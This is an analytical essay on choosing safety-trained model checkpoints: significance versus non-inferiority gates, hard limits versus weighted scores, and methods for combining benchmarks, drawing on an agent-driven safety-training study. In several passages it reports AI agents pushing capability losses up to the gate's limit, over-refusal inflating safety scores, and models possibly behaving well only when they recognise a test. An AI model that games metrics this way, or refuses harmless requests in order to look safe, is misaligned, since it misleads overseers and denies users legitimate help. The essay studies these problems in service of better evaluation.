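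The 5% can be left unchanged only because the checkpoint has to pass every test. In his 2026 paper, Schultzberg also argues, more loosely, that it can be left unchanged because wrongly passing a guardrail does no harm if the main metric has truly improved, since shipping the change is then correct. That argument doesn't apply to safety training, where the gate should stop a checkpoint that has truly become safer but lost too much capability.

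Spotify's full rule has a further condition that doesn't suit this problem well. Schultzberg and colleagues write that a feature must pass the non-inferiority test on every guardrail and show no statistically significant decline on any metric. The second condition is reasonable for most new features, which aren't supposed to make a guardrail worse. But safety training often reduces capability a little, and with a large enough test this condition would reject a checkpoint for a tiny but real loss. The paper uses a stricter significance level for each test of decline, but this only increases the number of questions needed before the problem appears.

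### The gate in the Anthropic study

The Anthropic study used a very lenient version of the significance gate. A method failed only if its whole 95% confidence interval on MMLU, GSM8K or IFEval lay below the baseline's. The two intervals still touch, and the method passes, as long as

L ≤ 1.96 × (SE of the baseline + SE of the candidate)

For two models that score around 70%, each score has a standard error of 2.6 points on MMLU's 300 questions and 3.2 points on the 200 questions of GSM8K or IFEval. The gate therefore allows a loss of about 10.4 points on MMLU and 12.7 points on the other two benchmarks. If the models score around 50%, the allowed losses rise to 11.3 and 13.9 points. Chen and colleagues' own estimate of the allowed loss is roughly 11 to 13 points.

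The rule is more lenient than an ordinary significance test because it adds the two standard errors, and their sum is larger than the standard error of the difference. On 200 questions, any loss above 9.8 points would be significant at the usual 95% level in an ordinary unpaired test, whatever the two scores were. A paired test would usually detect smaller losses, down to about 6 points if 20% of the answers changed.

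The capability limit had to allow some large losses. IFEval scores fell for all ten reported methods, with drops of 9.5 to 12.0 points for the prompt injection, deception, jailbreak, privacy and hallucination methods. MMLU scores stayed the same or rose for eight of the ten methods, and GSM8K scores did so for seven. Chen and colleagues give figures for two of the GSM8K losses, 10.0 points for the reward-hacking method and 5.0 for the social-bias method.

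They explain that each of these drops lies inside its confidence interval. That is true under the overlap rule, but the largest losses would have been significant in an ordinary test. All ten results also fell, which is hard to attribute to chance. Ten independent coin tosses would all come up tails about once in a thousand tries. The ten results aren't fully independent, because they use the same 200 prompts and only five starting models, but the simplest explanation is that the training made the models worse at following instructions.

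Chen and colleagues write that the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged." That is a fair reading, but other parts of the paper describe the methods as preserving general capability, which is a stronger claim. The blog version's summary uses "largely preserving", which is closer to the results. Chen and colleagues also note that the methods may have harmed abilities that the three benchmarks don't measure.

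With a 3-point limit on each benchmark, at least seven of the ten reported methods would have failed even the observed-loss gate. Five would have failed on IFEval, and the reward-hacking and social-bias methods would have failed on GSM8K. With only 200 questions, almost no method could have passed the non-inferiority gate. If 10% of answers changed, a model would have had to score at least 0.7 points above the baseline to pass.

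The samples were small because the evaluator ran the three benchmarks on every submitted method, and the researchers wanted the whole set to finish in minutes on one GPU. A quick check makes sense during a search like that, but the researchers could then have run a much larger test on the ten winners alone. MMLU has 14,042 test questions, enough for a much larger sample on that benchmark.

The bigger problem is that the allowed loss of 11 to 13 points follows from the number of questions and the overlap rule, and nobody chose it. With 2,000 questions per benchmark, the same rule would have allowed a loss of only about 4 points, even though users' needs would be the same.

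### Why winners gather at the limit

The five large IFEval losses are close to the maximum the gate allowed, as one would expect when a search rewards safety and ignores capability until a model fails the gate. The best-scoring methods therefore had a reason to use up the permitted loss. The agents knew that capability had to stay above a floor, and 63% of their methods included something to protect it. In notes added to the shared survey, one agent recommended a technique as a low-overhead way to "buy back capability margin".

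Chen and colleagues found clearer evidence in two further experiments on larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. Twelve agents spent a week on each model trying to improve ten kinds of safety at once, as measured by Petri. A model can look safer in such an audit by refusing harmless requests (over-refusal), so the researchers also set a limit on over-refusal. A judge rated it in each conversation from 1 (none) to 10, and the limit was the upper end of the untrained model's confidence interval. A submission failed if its own confidence interval lay entirely above that limit.

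| Model | Line | Winner's average | Winner's 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 1.024 | 1.047 | 1.024 to 1.071 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.005 | 1.015 | 1.004 to 1.030 |

The winning GLM checkpoint passed the capability test with no margin, and the winning Qwen checkpoint passed by 0.001. Both had an average capability loss above the limit and passed only because the test allows for uncertainty in the measurement.

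One cause of this crowding is the trade-off between safety and over-refusal. On GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring submission closed about 48% of the safety gap on the study's combined score, compared with 21.6% for the winner, but it failed the over-refusal gate with a rating of 1.87. Every submission that scored between those two also failed the gate. If refusing more raises the safety score, the best passing submission will usually refuse almost as much as the gate allows.

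Measurement error adds to the crowding. Because of it, some submissions just over the limit will pass and some just within it will fail. The search keeps the passing submission with the highest safety score, which is likely to be one that refused a little too much. The winner's true over-refusal is therefore probably somewhat worse than measured. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the Qwen winner's pass involves real measurement noise.

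The same thing happens in the invented run. D is the safest checkpoint that passes the observed-loss gate, and its observed losses in maths and instructions are both exactly at the 3-point limit. If those are its true losses, D would pass both tests only about a quarter of the time when they are repeated with fresh questions.

The over-refusal figures are still very low on a scale that runs to 10, so the practical effect on users may be small. The gate may have been too strict for Qwen2.5-72B. It rejected a submission with a safety score of 42.8, higher than the winner's 38.7, solely because its over-refusal interval ran from 1.011 to 1.061. The significance gate's other flaw is that, when the measurement is precise, it rejects an increase that may be too small to matter.

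A non-inferiority gate would have passed a submission if the upper end of its interval was below an acceptable level. If that level had been 1.1, both winners would have passed, and so would the rejected submission with the higher safety score. The 1.1 is an illustration chosen in hindsight, but a developer could set the level in advance by reading conversations with different ratings.

Candidates will also cluster near the cutoff of a non-inferiority gate, but that cutoff is stricter than the capability limit. With 4,000 questions and a 3-point limit, they would cluster just below an observed loss of 2.18 points, which leaves 0.82 points for measurement error. The developer should still retest the chosen checkpoint's capability on new questions and publish the measured loss, because a "pass" alone doesn't show how close the checkpoint came to failing.

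## Choosing between a hard limit and a weighted score

A hard limit rejects every candidate whose capability loss exceeds m and keeps the safest of the rest. A weighted score rejects nothing. It ranks the candidates by

score = safety gain − w × capability loss

where the weight w is the number of safety points the developer would give up to save one point of capability. With w = 2, a checkpoint that gains 10 points of safety and loses 3 of capability scores 4.

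Both rules come from multi-objective optimisation, the study of problems with several conflicting goals, where they are called the epsilon-constraint method and the weighted-sum method. The epsilon-constraint method, named after the usual symbol for the limit, maximises one goal and sets limits on the others, as the first section did for the checkpoint problem.

The examples below use mean safety and mean capability from the invented run. They treat the measured losses as accurate and do not cover how to test them.

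### The frontier

The frontier is the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. If the invented run had a checkpoint with mean safety of 72 and mean capability of 68, it would be off the frontier, because B is better on both. The developer can discard such a candidate without deciding how to weigh capability against safety.

Among the actual candidates, each step up in safety loses some capability, so all six models, including the baseline, are on the frontier. The next table shows the settings at which each one is the best choice.

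| Candidate | Safety gain | Capability loss | Weights at which it wins | Limits at which it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | above 21 | below 0.33 |
| A | 7 | 0.33 | 9 to 21 | 0.33 to 1 |
| B | 13 | 1 | 7.5 to 9 | 1 to 1.67 |
| C | 18 | 1.67 | 1.875 to 7.5 | 1.67 to 2.33 |
| D | 19 | 2.33 | none | 2.33 to 7 |
| E | 28 | 7 | below 1.875 | 7 and above |

A limit of 1.5 points selects B, 2.0 selects C, 2.5 selects D and 7.0 selects E. The range of limits that selects D is more than twice as wide as the ranges for A, B and C combined. But no weight gives D the highest score, because it outscores C only if w is below 1.5 and E only if w is above 1.93.

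### Why no weight selects D

Suppose the developer plots safety gain against capability loss. The weight sets the slope of a line, and the weighted score selects the first point the line touches as it moves down. D lies in a dent in the frontier, slightly below the straight line from C to E, so the moving line always touches C or E before D. The manual for *Optimization Toolbox*, a software package, uses the same picture to explain the problem and offers the epsilon-constraint method as a way to avoid it.

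The standard reference, *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997), gives a geometrical argument for why weighted sums miss these points. It also discusses why evenly spaced weights don't produce evenly spaced solutions. In the invented run, whole-number weights from 1 to 20 select A eleven times, C six times, and B and E once each, with A and B tied at a weight of 9. A developer who tried all 20 weights could easily conclude that A was the robust choice, when it is only the winner over the widest range of weights.

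*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example in which the whole frontier is non-convex. The task is to minimize cos(x), for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. But minimizing a weighted sum, cos(x) plus a weight times sin(x), never gives that answer. Any weight below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin(x) is twice the limit, and any weight above 1 gives x = 0, where cos(x) is largest. If a training run had a frontier of that shape, a weighted score could select only the baseline or the most heavily altered checkpoint.

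The dent in the invented run is much shallower. At w = 1.875, D scores 0.25 points less than C and E, so a developer who values capability at that rate loses almost nothing by choosing D. If D's mean safety were one point higher, the dent would disappear and D would win at weights from 1.71 to 3. Measurement error can easily shift a score by a point, so a small dent in measured scores may not exist in the true ones.

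### How much depends on the setting

The developer can't tell from a weight which trade-offs it implies. Someone who chooses 1.8 because it sounds moderate gets E, which has large losses in maths and instruction following, while a weight of 2 selects C. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a weight has no meaning on its own, because it depends on the units of the quantities it combines. If the developer switched from safety points to the share of the safety gap closed, the same weight would select a different checkpoint.

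They also show how hard it can be to hit a target by adjusting a weight. They trained a small classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%, and tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average near 50%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The weight that came closest to the target gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for a method that targeted 70% directly.

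Much of this objection concerns training, where trying each new weight requires a full run. A developer choosing among saved checkpoints can re-rank them with a new weight in seconds. But this also makes it easy to adjust the weight until the preferred checkpoint ranks first, so the developer should fix the weight in advance, as they would a limit.

A different weakness of a hard limit is that tiny differences can decide the result. With a limit of 2.0, C passes and D fails, each by a third of a point, which is two answers out of 600 on three benchmarks of 200 questions each. That choice matters little, since D is only one point safer than C. But moving the limit from 6.9 to 7.0 changes the choice from D to E, which is 9 points safer and has lost another 4.67 points of capability.

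A weighted score also switches abruptly, as it does from E to C at 1.875, but the developer values the two checkpoints equally at that point. A hard limit can switch from one checkpoint to another even when the developer considers one of them better.

### The case for a hard limit

The main advantage of a hard limit is that other people can understand and check it. "No benchmark fell by more than 3 points" is either true or false, and a developer who later changes the 3 to a 5 has visibly relaxed the rule. Ramirez and colleagues argue that lowering a weight in a weighted score also relaxes a requirement but can pass for routine tuning.

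This advantage disappears if the limit has no number. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) prefers checkpoints whose knowledge and maths scores hold steady or show "only a minor decrease". Two careful readers could apply that limit and keep different checkpoints.

A hard limit also prevents a large safety gain from making up for a failure elsewhere. This matters most when the failure makes the safety score itself unreliable, because it then makes no sense to weigh one against the other. In their runs on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any submission that produced noticeably more gibberish than the untrained model, because the judge rates gibberish as harmless. They also rejected submissions that more often showed signs of recognising the test, since a model might behave well only when it is being tested.

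Ramirez and colleagues advise deciding first whether the quantity is a requirement or a preference, and using a limit only for a requirement. In one of their examples, a language model must give no unsafe responses, so the limit is on safety and helpfulness is maximised. In the checkpoint problem, the limit is on capability loss and safety is maximised. A capability limit alone can therefore lead to choosing a model that is barely safer than the baseline, such as A, so a developer who needs a minimum level of safety before release has to add a second limit for it.

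### The case for a weighted score

A weighted score suits losses that matter by degree. Losing 2.4 points of capability is slightly worse than losing 2.3, but few users would accept one and reject the other. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a hard limit can be sharper than the problem warrants, and that penalties may be better for soft preferences.

With a hard limit, differences in capability loss among the candidates that pass also don't affect the choice. If the limit were 6.9, a checkpoint that lost 6.9 points would beat D if it were a tenth of a point safer. A weighted score with any sensible weight would penalize that checkpoint for the extra 4.57 points of lost capability. It would also reflect such differences among candidates that exceed the limit.

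Published studies do use combined scores to choose settings. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, looked for the best way to blend the weights of eight specialised versions of a model. Their selection score was

AVG = (instructions + maths + coding + translation + safety) / 5

They measured this average for 36 simple blends, fitted a curve to predict it for the others, and chose the blend with the highest prediction. Equal weights still set a trade-off between safety and capability. Maximising this average is the same as maximising safety plus four times the mean of the other scores, so w is 4. The same method applied to the invented run, with mean safety and three capability benchmarks, gives w = 3 and selects C.

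Their results on Llama-3.1-8B show how an average can hide a trade-off. Their blend was 17.4 points higher on safety and 17.7 points lower on translation than the blends that another search method found using the same score. These differences almost cancel in the average, but a developer with multilingual users would hardly see them as equivalent and would want a separate limit on translation loss.

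Both of the safety benchmarks in that study contain only harmful requests, so the selection score didn't penalise over-refusal. Jeong and colleagues checked for it afterwards with 940 harmless prompts. Their Llama blend refused 16.3% of them, the highest average rate among the 11 methods they compared. They then calculated a balanced safety score:

balanced safety = (share of harmful requests refused + 100 − share of harmless requests refused) / 2

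The balanced score treats refusing a harmless request as being as bad as answering a harmful one. The blend refused 75.6% of harmful requests and had a balanced score of 79.6. It fell from first to second in the overall ranking on the held-out benchmarks when this score replaced the original safety score, and came third when safety was left out.

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) also uses a combined measure, an F1 score, to choose its training settings. It measures unsafe answers and over-refusals, and the settings with the highest F1 included stopping after two passes through the data. F1 scores normally use a harmonic mean, which gives more influence to the lower of two numbers. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) applies the harmonic mean directly to safety S and compliance C,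 where C is 100 minus the over-refusal rate:

harmonic mean = 2 × S × C / (S + C)

A model with S = 95 and C = 40 has the same ordinary average, 67.5, as one with S = 70 and C = 65. The harmonic mean is 56.3 for the first and 67.4 for the second, so a high S can't easily make up for refusing most harmless requests.

The harmonic mean is a poor substitute for a capability limit, though, because it penalises low scores rather than large losses. In the invented run, the harmonic mean of mean safety and mean capability is highest at checkpoint E, where capability has fallen from 70 to 63 but still isn't especially low.

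### Rules in between

One compromise charges for capability only beyond the limit:

score = safety gain − w × (capability loss − m), with no charge if the loss is below m

With a limit of 2 points, this rule selects E for weights below 1.93, D for weights between 1.93 and 3, and C for weights above 3. It can select D because the penalty starts partway along the frontier. As the weight rises, the rule approaches a hard limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt this kind of penalty from their criticism because it applies only when the limit is exceeded. The rule suits a developer who has a limit in mind but would accept a small overshoot for a large gain in safety.

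Another compromise is to set a hard floor and use a weighted score above it. Suppose the developer rejects any checkpoint with a mean loss above 3 points and ranks the rest by weighted score. This excludes E, so D now ranks first at any weight below 1.5, and C ranks first between 1.5 and 7.5. This combination seems the most useful when some losses are unacceptable and smaller ones still matter, but the developer has to justify both the floor and the weight.

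Lexicographic order ranks candidates by the most important goal and uses the second goal only to break ties. With safety first, it selects E, and would even if E had lost 40 points of capability. With capability first, it selects the baseline. Exact ties are rare in measured scores, so in practice strict lexicographic order ignores the second goal. It makes more sense after a hard limit has removed the unacceptable candidates, when capability can be used to choose between checkpoints of nearly equal safety.

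The developer can also publish the whole frontier and let readers apply their own weights. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) plots the refusal rates for harmless and harmful requests separately at each measured checkpoint, so a reader can see what improved or worsened with each further stretch of training. *HeadEdit* (2026), on adjusting how models behave, also measures the share of safe requests answered and the share of unsafe requests refused without combining them into a weighted score. The developer still has to choose a checkpoint, but for most runs publishing the frontier adds only a few rows to a table, and it makes that choice easier to criticise.

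### What the over-refusal gate cost in the Anthropic study

The choice of rule made a large difference in the two week-long runs where AI agents worked on ten alignment failures at once. On GLM-4-32B, the gates rejected 73 of the 340 scored submissions. Of those 73, 69 failed on over-refusal, including 63 that failed only on over-refusal. On Qwen2.5-72B, the gates rejected 90 of 227 scored submissions. Of those 90, 84 failed on over-refusal and 24 failed on a loss in maths, with some failing both.

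The best rejected submission outscored the winner by 48.02 to 21.61 on GLM and by 54.42 to 38.66 on Qwen. The next table breaks down the GLM result by safety dimension, starting with the one where the rejected submission led by the most. Each figure is the share of the gap to a perfect score that the submission closed.

| Safety dimension | Best rejected submission | Winner | Lead of the rejected submission (points) |
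|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment or hate | 88.3% | 32.5% | 55.8 |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 64.5% | 16.7% | 47.8 |
| Self-harm | 57.8% | 13.3% | 44.5 |
| Harmful uplift (practical help with causing harm) | 43.2% | 9.4% | 33.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 73.7% | 42.5% | 31.2 |
| Deception | 48.6% | 22.9% | 25.7 |
| Sexual content | 76.7% | 53.7% | 23.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 30.2% | 14.2% | 16.0 |
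| Misinformation | 17.8% | 11.8% | 6.0 |
| Child safety | 30.9% | 37.8% | −6.9 |

The rejected submission was better on nine of the ten. It is hard to tell how much of its lead came from real safety and how much from refusing requests it should have answered.

Chen and colleagues have good evidence that refusing more can inflate a safety score. In a separate experiment, they had teams of agents each work on a single jailbreak benchmark. On HarmBench, the methods that the over-refusal gate rejected closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those it accepted. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the figures were 95.2% and 43.1%. Compliance with harmless requests fell as low as 6%, while the required minimum was 58%.

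The rejected GLM submission was much less extreme. Its average over-refusal rating was 1.87 on a scale where 1 means no unjustified refusal, 5 means excessive caution about an ambiguous request, and 10 means refusing something plainly harmless. That average could come from about 10% of conversations rated 10 and the rest rated 1, or from about 22% rated 5 and the rest rated 1. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, although the first would annoy ordinary users much more than the second.

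The table doesn't show whether the submission's gains came from simply refusing, either. Refusals could explain the big gains on sycophancy and deception, since a model that declines to engage can't flatter or deceive anyone. But if the submission had refused everything suspicious, it should have done at least as well on child safety as the passing submission, and it did slightly worse.

A weighted score would probably have kept the rejected GLM submission. It led the passing submission by 26.4 safety points and was 0.82 points worse on over-refusal, so it wins unless each point of over-refusal counts as much as more than about 32 points of safety. That weight is very high. A weight of 12 would already cancel a perfect safety score of 100 for a model that refused everything, since that model would rate 10 on over-refusal, 9 points above the bottom of the scale. At a weight of 12, the rejected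 submission still wins by about 38 to 21. This comparison assumes that the safety score is accurate and that each step on the over-refusal scale is equally bad.

The rating may also understate the problem. The judge rated over-refusal in the same adversarial conversations it used to measure safety, and those presumably contain few ordinary requests. If a model had started refusing everyday questions, these conversations might include few examples of it. A separate set of harmless prompts, like the one Jeong and colleagues used, would have tested this directly.

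On Qwen, the strict result is easier to defend for the four highest-scoring submissions, which scored from 54.42 down to 43.34. They failed the maths gate as well as the over-refusal gate, so they had lost an ability unrelated to refusing. The fifth failed only the over-refusal gate. It was 4.15 points safer than the winner and only 0.019 points worse on over-refusal, so a weighted score would have ranked it above the winner unless a point of over-refusal counted for more than about 220 points of safety, which no plausible weighting would support.

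Chen and colleagues say the gate lowers the safety score rather than making the model less helpful, and suggest that a method might reach the higher scores without extra refusals. That seems fair, but the gate probably excluded some real safety gains along with the refusals, especially on GLM. A fair test would compare how often submissions help with harmful requests when they refuse the same share of harmless ones. A table of the best safety score at each level of over-refusal would also show how much of GLM's 26-point gap a slightly looser limit could have closed.

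## Combining several benchmarks into one score

Most of the rules so far have used mean safety and mean capability, which are equal-weight averages. With k benchmarks, the average is

mean score = (score 1 + score 2 + … + score k) / k

Averages like this are common in safety work. *Yuvion LLM* (2026), which introduces a model for content moderation and AI safety, averages the benchmarks in each group this way and offers the results as short summaries for comparing models. That's a reasonable use, but a developer who picks a checkpoint by its average assumes that a gain on one benchmark can make up for a loss on another, that a point is worth the same on every benchmark, and that the benchmarks measure different things. All three assumptions cause problems in the invented run.

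### When a gain pays for a loss

C passes a 2-point limit on mean capability loss despite its 9-point fall in instructions, because knowledge and maths each rose 2 points.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that a weighted average can rank a system higher even though it is worse on a critical measure, whatever positive weights are chosen. Suppose one system scores 100 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third, critical one, while another scores 60 on all three. With equal weights, the averages are 66.7 and 60. A heavy enough weight on the critical benchmark would reverse this ranking, but the first system would still outscore a system with low enough equal scores on all three. The paper concludes that a combined score can be used to rank systems that already meet the requirements but shouldn't be used to decide whether they meet them.

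A limit on each benchmark follows that advice. A limit on the mean of k benchmarks lets one of them fall by k times the limit if the others hold steady, and further if the others rise. With a 2-point limit on the mean, one benchmark could fall 6 points if there are three benchmarks and 20 if there are ten, so adding benchmarks loosens the rule. The largest IFEval loss in the Anthropic study, 12.0 points, would have lowered the mean by only 4.0 points if the other two capability scores had stayed level.

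The mean of several benchmarks is less noisy than a single benchmark score. If 10% of answers change on each 400-question test, the paired standard error is 1.58 points for one benchmark and 0.91 for the mean of three. A developer can therefore set a tight limit on the mean loss and a looser one on the loss for each benchmark. If those limits are 2.5 and 4 points, checkpoints A, B and D pass based on their observed losses, C and E fail, and the developer keeps D.

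### What a point is worth

Checkpoint C gained 44 points on jailbreaks, 10 on honesty and 0 on sycophancy, for a mean safety gain of 18. Jailbreaks account for four fifths of the total gain, partly because the baseline scored only 40 there, which left 60 points to gain, compared with 20 on sycophancy. Equal weights give the most influence to the benchmark with the most room to improve.

A benchmark near its ceiling has almost no influence on an average score. If the baseline resists 98% of some attack and a checkpoint resists 99.5%, training has removed three quarters of the failures, but a three-benchmark average rises by only half a point. Raising jailbreak resistance from 40% to 41.5% increases the average by the same amount but removes only 2.5% of the jailbreak failures.

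Some developers pool all the questions and report the overall share correct, which weights each benchmark by its number of questions. If the jailbreak test had 600 questions and the other two safety tests had 200 each, C's pooled safety score would be 80.4 and D's 76.2, although D has the higher equal-weight average. Pooling can distort capability scores in the same way. If the developer ran all 14,042 MMLU questions and 200 each for maths and instructions, C's pooled capability score would be 1.8 points above the baseline, because its 9-point loss would barely affect the total.

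Pooling questions from several benchmarks makes sense when the benchmarks all sample one kind of question. Otherwise each benchmark's weight depends on how many questions it happens to have. Topics within a single benchmark are weighted the same way. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) examined 19 benchmarks and removed questions from overrepresented topics. Scores changed substantially on benchmarks where models did much better in some topics than in others, and stayed fairly stable on the rest.

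### Benchmarks that overlap

D leads C in mean safety by 79.0 to 78.0. If the developer adds a second jailbreak benchmark so similar to the first that each checkpoint gets the same score on both, C's average rises to 79.5 and D's falls to 77.25. The choice between them reverses even though the second benchmark adds no new information about either checkpoint.

Averages used in practice can include benchmarks that nearly duplicate each other. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied the scores of 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which weighted six benchmarks equally. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96 (1 would mean the same order). When Sha and Zhao dropped MMLU-Pro from the average, the leading model fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. They estimated that the six scores contained roughly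 two independent signals.

Benchmarks overlap to varying degrees. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) found an average rank correlation of 0.487 across 12 benchmarks, and argues that a redundant benchmark can still be worth keeping to represent what a group of benchmarks has in common. A second jailbreak test also reduces noise by adding questions. Its only drawback is that it gives jailbreak resistance more weight in the combined score.

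The easy remedy is to average similar benchmarks first and then average the group scores. With the two jailbreak tests in one group, D again leads by 79 to 78. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) generalizes this method. The developer specifies a distance between each pair of benchmarks, and benchmarks that are close together share weight. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) also makes related benchmarks share weight.

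Berriaud and Wattenhofer show why it is difficult to handle near-copies of a benchmark. If a benchmark and its near-copies must together keep the weight the original had, and benchmarks in symmetrical positions must get equal weight, then two almost identical benchmarks can end up with quite different weights, 1/4 and 1/8 in their example. They therefore use a weaker requirement, that adding a near-copy doesn't change the weights of distant benchmarks. Developers still have to decide how to measure the distance between benchmarks.

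Correlations from public leaderboards are a risky way to measure how much benchmarks overlap, because they depend on which models are included. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH, a maths benchmark, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, among 188 selected models, but about +0.50 across all 4,576. Checkpoints from one training run are a different population from either, and five checkpoints are too few to estimate a correlation. Grouping benchmarks by the content of their questions seems safer, provided the developer does it before seeing the scores.

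If two benchmarks really are negatively correlated, no weighted average of them will represent both well. Sha and Zhao prove that when the correlation between two benchmarks is r, the highest correlation a weighted average can have with both at once is √((1 + r) / 2), which is about 0.42 for r = −0.64.

### The same run under seven rules

The next table shows the results of seven ways of combining the safety benchmarks. Higher is better in every row except average rank. The last column shows the checkpoint chosen from A, B and C, the only ones whose mean capability loss is at most 2 points.

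| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 67 | 73 | 78 | 79 | 88 | C |
| Mean headroom closed | 0.172 | 0.306 | 0.328 | 0.453 | 0.644 | C |
| Worst score | 50 | 62 | 70 | 72 | 84 | C |
| Worst headroom closed | 0.150 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.500 | B |
| Geometric mean of headroom closed | 0.171 | 0.302 | 0 | 0.449 | 0.630 | B |
| Mean standardised score | −0.60 | −0.02 | −0.13 | 0.66 | 1.49 | B |
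| Average rank | 4.67 | 3.33 | 3.83 | 2.33 | 1.00 | B |

Every rule puts E first and D second. They disagree about C, the one checkpoint with a very uneven set of gains.

### Headroom closed and the worst benchmark

Headroom is the distance between the baseline's score and a perfect one, and

headroom closed = (candidate's score − baseline's score) / (100 − baseline's score)

C closes 44/60 (0.733) of the headroom on jailbreaks, 10/40 (0.25) on honesty and 0/20 (0) on sycophancy. Measuring gains as a share of headroom puts the benchmarks on a more comparable scale, and C's lead over B nearly disappears. C stays ahead because the mean still lets its large gain on jailbreaks make up for its lack of gain on sycophancy.

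Dividing by the headroom also magnifies noise when the baseline is already near a perfect score. On a 200-question test, one more correct answer closes 0.8% of the headroom if the baseline scores 40%, but 25% if it scores 98%. The formula also treats a perfect score as the target, which no model can reach if the answer key contains mistakes.

The developer can instead judge each checkpoint by its worst benchmark, so that a strong result on one benchmark can't make up for a weak result on another. The choice between B and C then depends on whether "worst" means the lowest score or the smallest share of headroom closed. C wins on lowest score, with 70 on honesty against B's 62 on jailbreaks, but B wins on headroom closed, with a minimum of 0.25 against C's zero. Headroom closed is the better measure here because the developer wants to know what training improved, and a low score may only mean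 that the benchmark is hard.

*E2A-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about financial charts, rejects using the lowest benchmark score as the combined score because it ignores improvement on the other benchmarks. Two checkpoints with the same lowest score would rank equally even if one were far safer on the other benchmarks. The minimum also tends to be too low when scores are noisy, because the lowest score is likely to be one that noise pushed down. This bias grows with the number of benchmarks.

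### The geometric mean

For k benchmarks, the geometric mean multiplies the shares of headroom closed and takes the k-th root:

geometric mean = (h₁ × h₂ × … × hₖ)^(1/k)

The geometric mean for B is the cube root of 0.367 × 0.30 × 0.25, or 0.302. For C it is zero because one of the factors is zero. The plain average selects C within the 2-point limit, and the geometric mean selects B.

The agents in the Anthropic study tried to raise this score. Chen and colleagues chose it to reward methods that improve every benchmark. It also influenced what people proposed. For example, the researcher who suggested choosing checkpoints by their worst family of prompts avoided preference training partly because that training might worsen one benchmark result and wipe out the whole score.

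A geometric mean heavily penalizes uneven gains. In an experiment on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues restricted the agents to supervised fine-tuning on public data. The best resulting method closed 41.0% of the headroom on one benchmark but only 1.5% on another. Its geometric mean over three benchmarks was 6.0%, whereas a plain average would have been at least 14%.

The geometric mean is very sensitive to small changes near the baseline. If C had answered two more of the 200 sycophancy questions correctly, its sycophancy score would be 81 instead of 80, and its geometric mean would be 0.209 instead of 0. With six more correct answers, C would tie with B. The paired standard error on such a test is about 2.2 points if 10% of answers change, so a 3-point difference could easily be luck. A checkpoint whose true performance on one benchmark hasn't changed will score zero about half the time and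 well above zero the rest of the time.

The formula doesn't work when a checkpoint falls below the baseline. The product is negative if one share is negative but positive if two are, so a checkpoint that got worse on two benchmarks could appear to have improved. The developer has to set the score to zero whenever a share is negative, as the Anthropic study does.

A barely positive geometric mean isn't good evidence of safety. For deception, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit one of the lowest-scoring methods that still had a positive mean. On the judge's scale, where lower is safer, it scored 8.1, worse than the untrained model's 7.5. For prompt injection, a similarly low-ranked method did slightly better than the untrained model, at 7.8 against 8.7.

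One possible fix is to replace very small shares with a fixed minimum. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, limits extreme values this way before taking a geometric mean. But the choice of minimum can change the ranking. C scores 0.122 with a minimum of 0.01, which puts it below A, and 0.209 with a minimum of 0.05, which puts it above A.

*fev-bench* also applies the geometric mean to a different quantity, each model's errors divided by a baseline's. The equivalent here is the share of the baseline's failures that remain, which is 0.267, 0.75 and 1 for C on the three benchmarks and 0.633, 0.70 and 0.75 for B. The geometric means are 0.585 for C and 0.693 for B, so this version selects C, which has the lower score. A developer who reports "the geometric mean" has to state what they multiplied, because multiplying the gains penalizes a checkpoint that improves little on one benchmark,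 while multiplying the remaining failures favors a checkpoint that improves very much on one.

### Standardised scores and ranks

A standardised score measures how far a candidate is from the average candidate:

standardised score = (candidate's score − mean of all candidates) / standard deviation of all candidates

The developer then averages the standardised scores across benchmarks. In the invented run, with the baseline included, the standard deviation is 17.7 points for jailbreaks and 3.8 for sycophancy, so one point of sycophancy counts as much as 4.7 points of jailbreak resistance. That could be sensible if sycophancy is hard to change. But if the candidates' scores on a benchmark differ mostly by chance, standardising gives those differences as much weight as real ones.

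The result also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose the developer adds a seventh model with scores of 66, 72 and 60. Its poor sycophancy score increases the spread on that benchmark, so B's 5-point lead over C there counts for less, and C overtakes B even though neither model has changed. *Balance of Benchmarks* adjusts for differences in difficulty with curves that place the scores on a common scale, an idea from educational testing. Curves fitted to a fixed set of outside models would avoid this problem, but a developer with one run and a few private benchmarks is unlikely to have the data to fit them.

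Average rank ignores the size of the differences between scores. Among the six models, B ranks fourth on jailbreaks and third on both honesty and sycophancy, so its average rank is 3.33. C ranks second on jailbreaks and fourth on honesty, and ties with the baseline for fifth on sycophancy, for an average of 3.83. C's 22-point lead over B on jailbreaks puts it two places ahead, because D is between them, while B's 2-point lead on honesty, which may be noise, puts it one place ahead.

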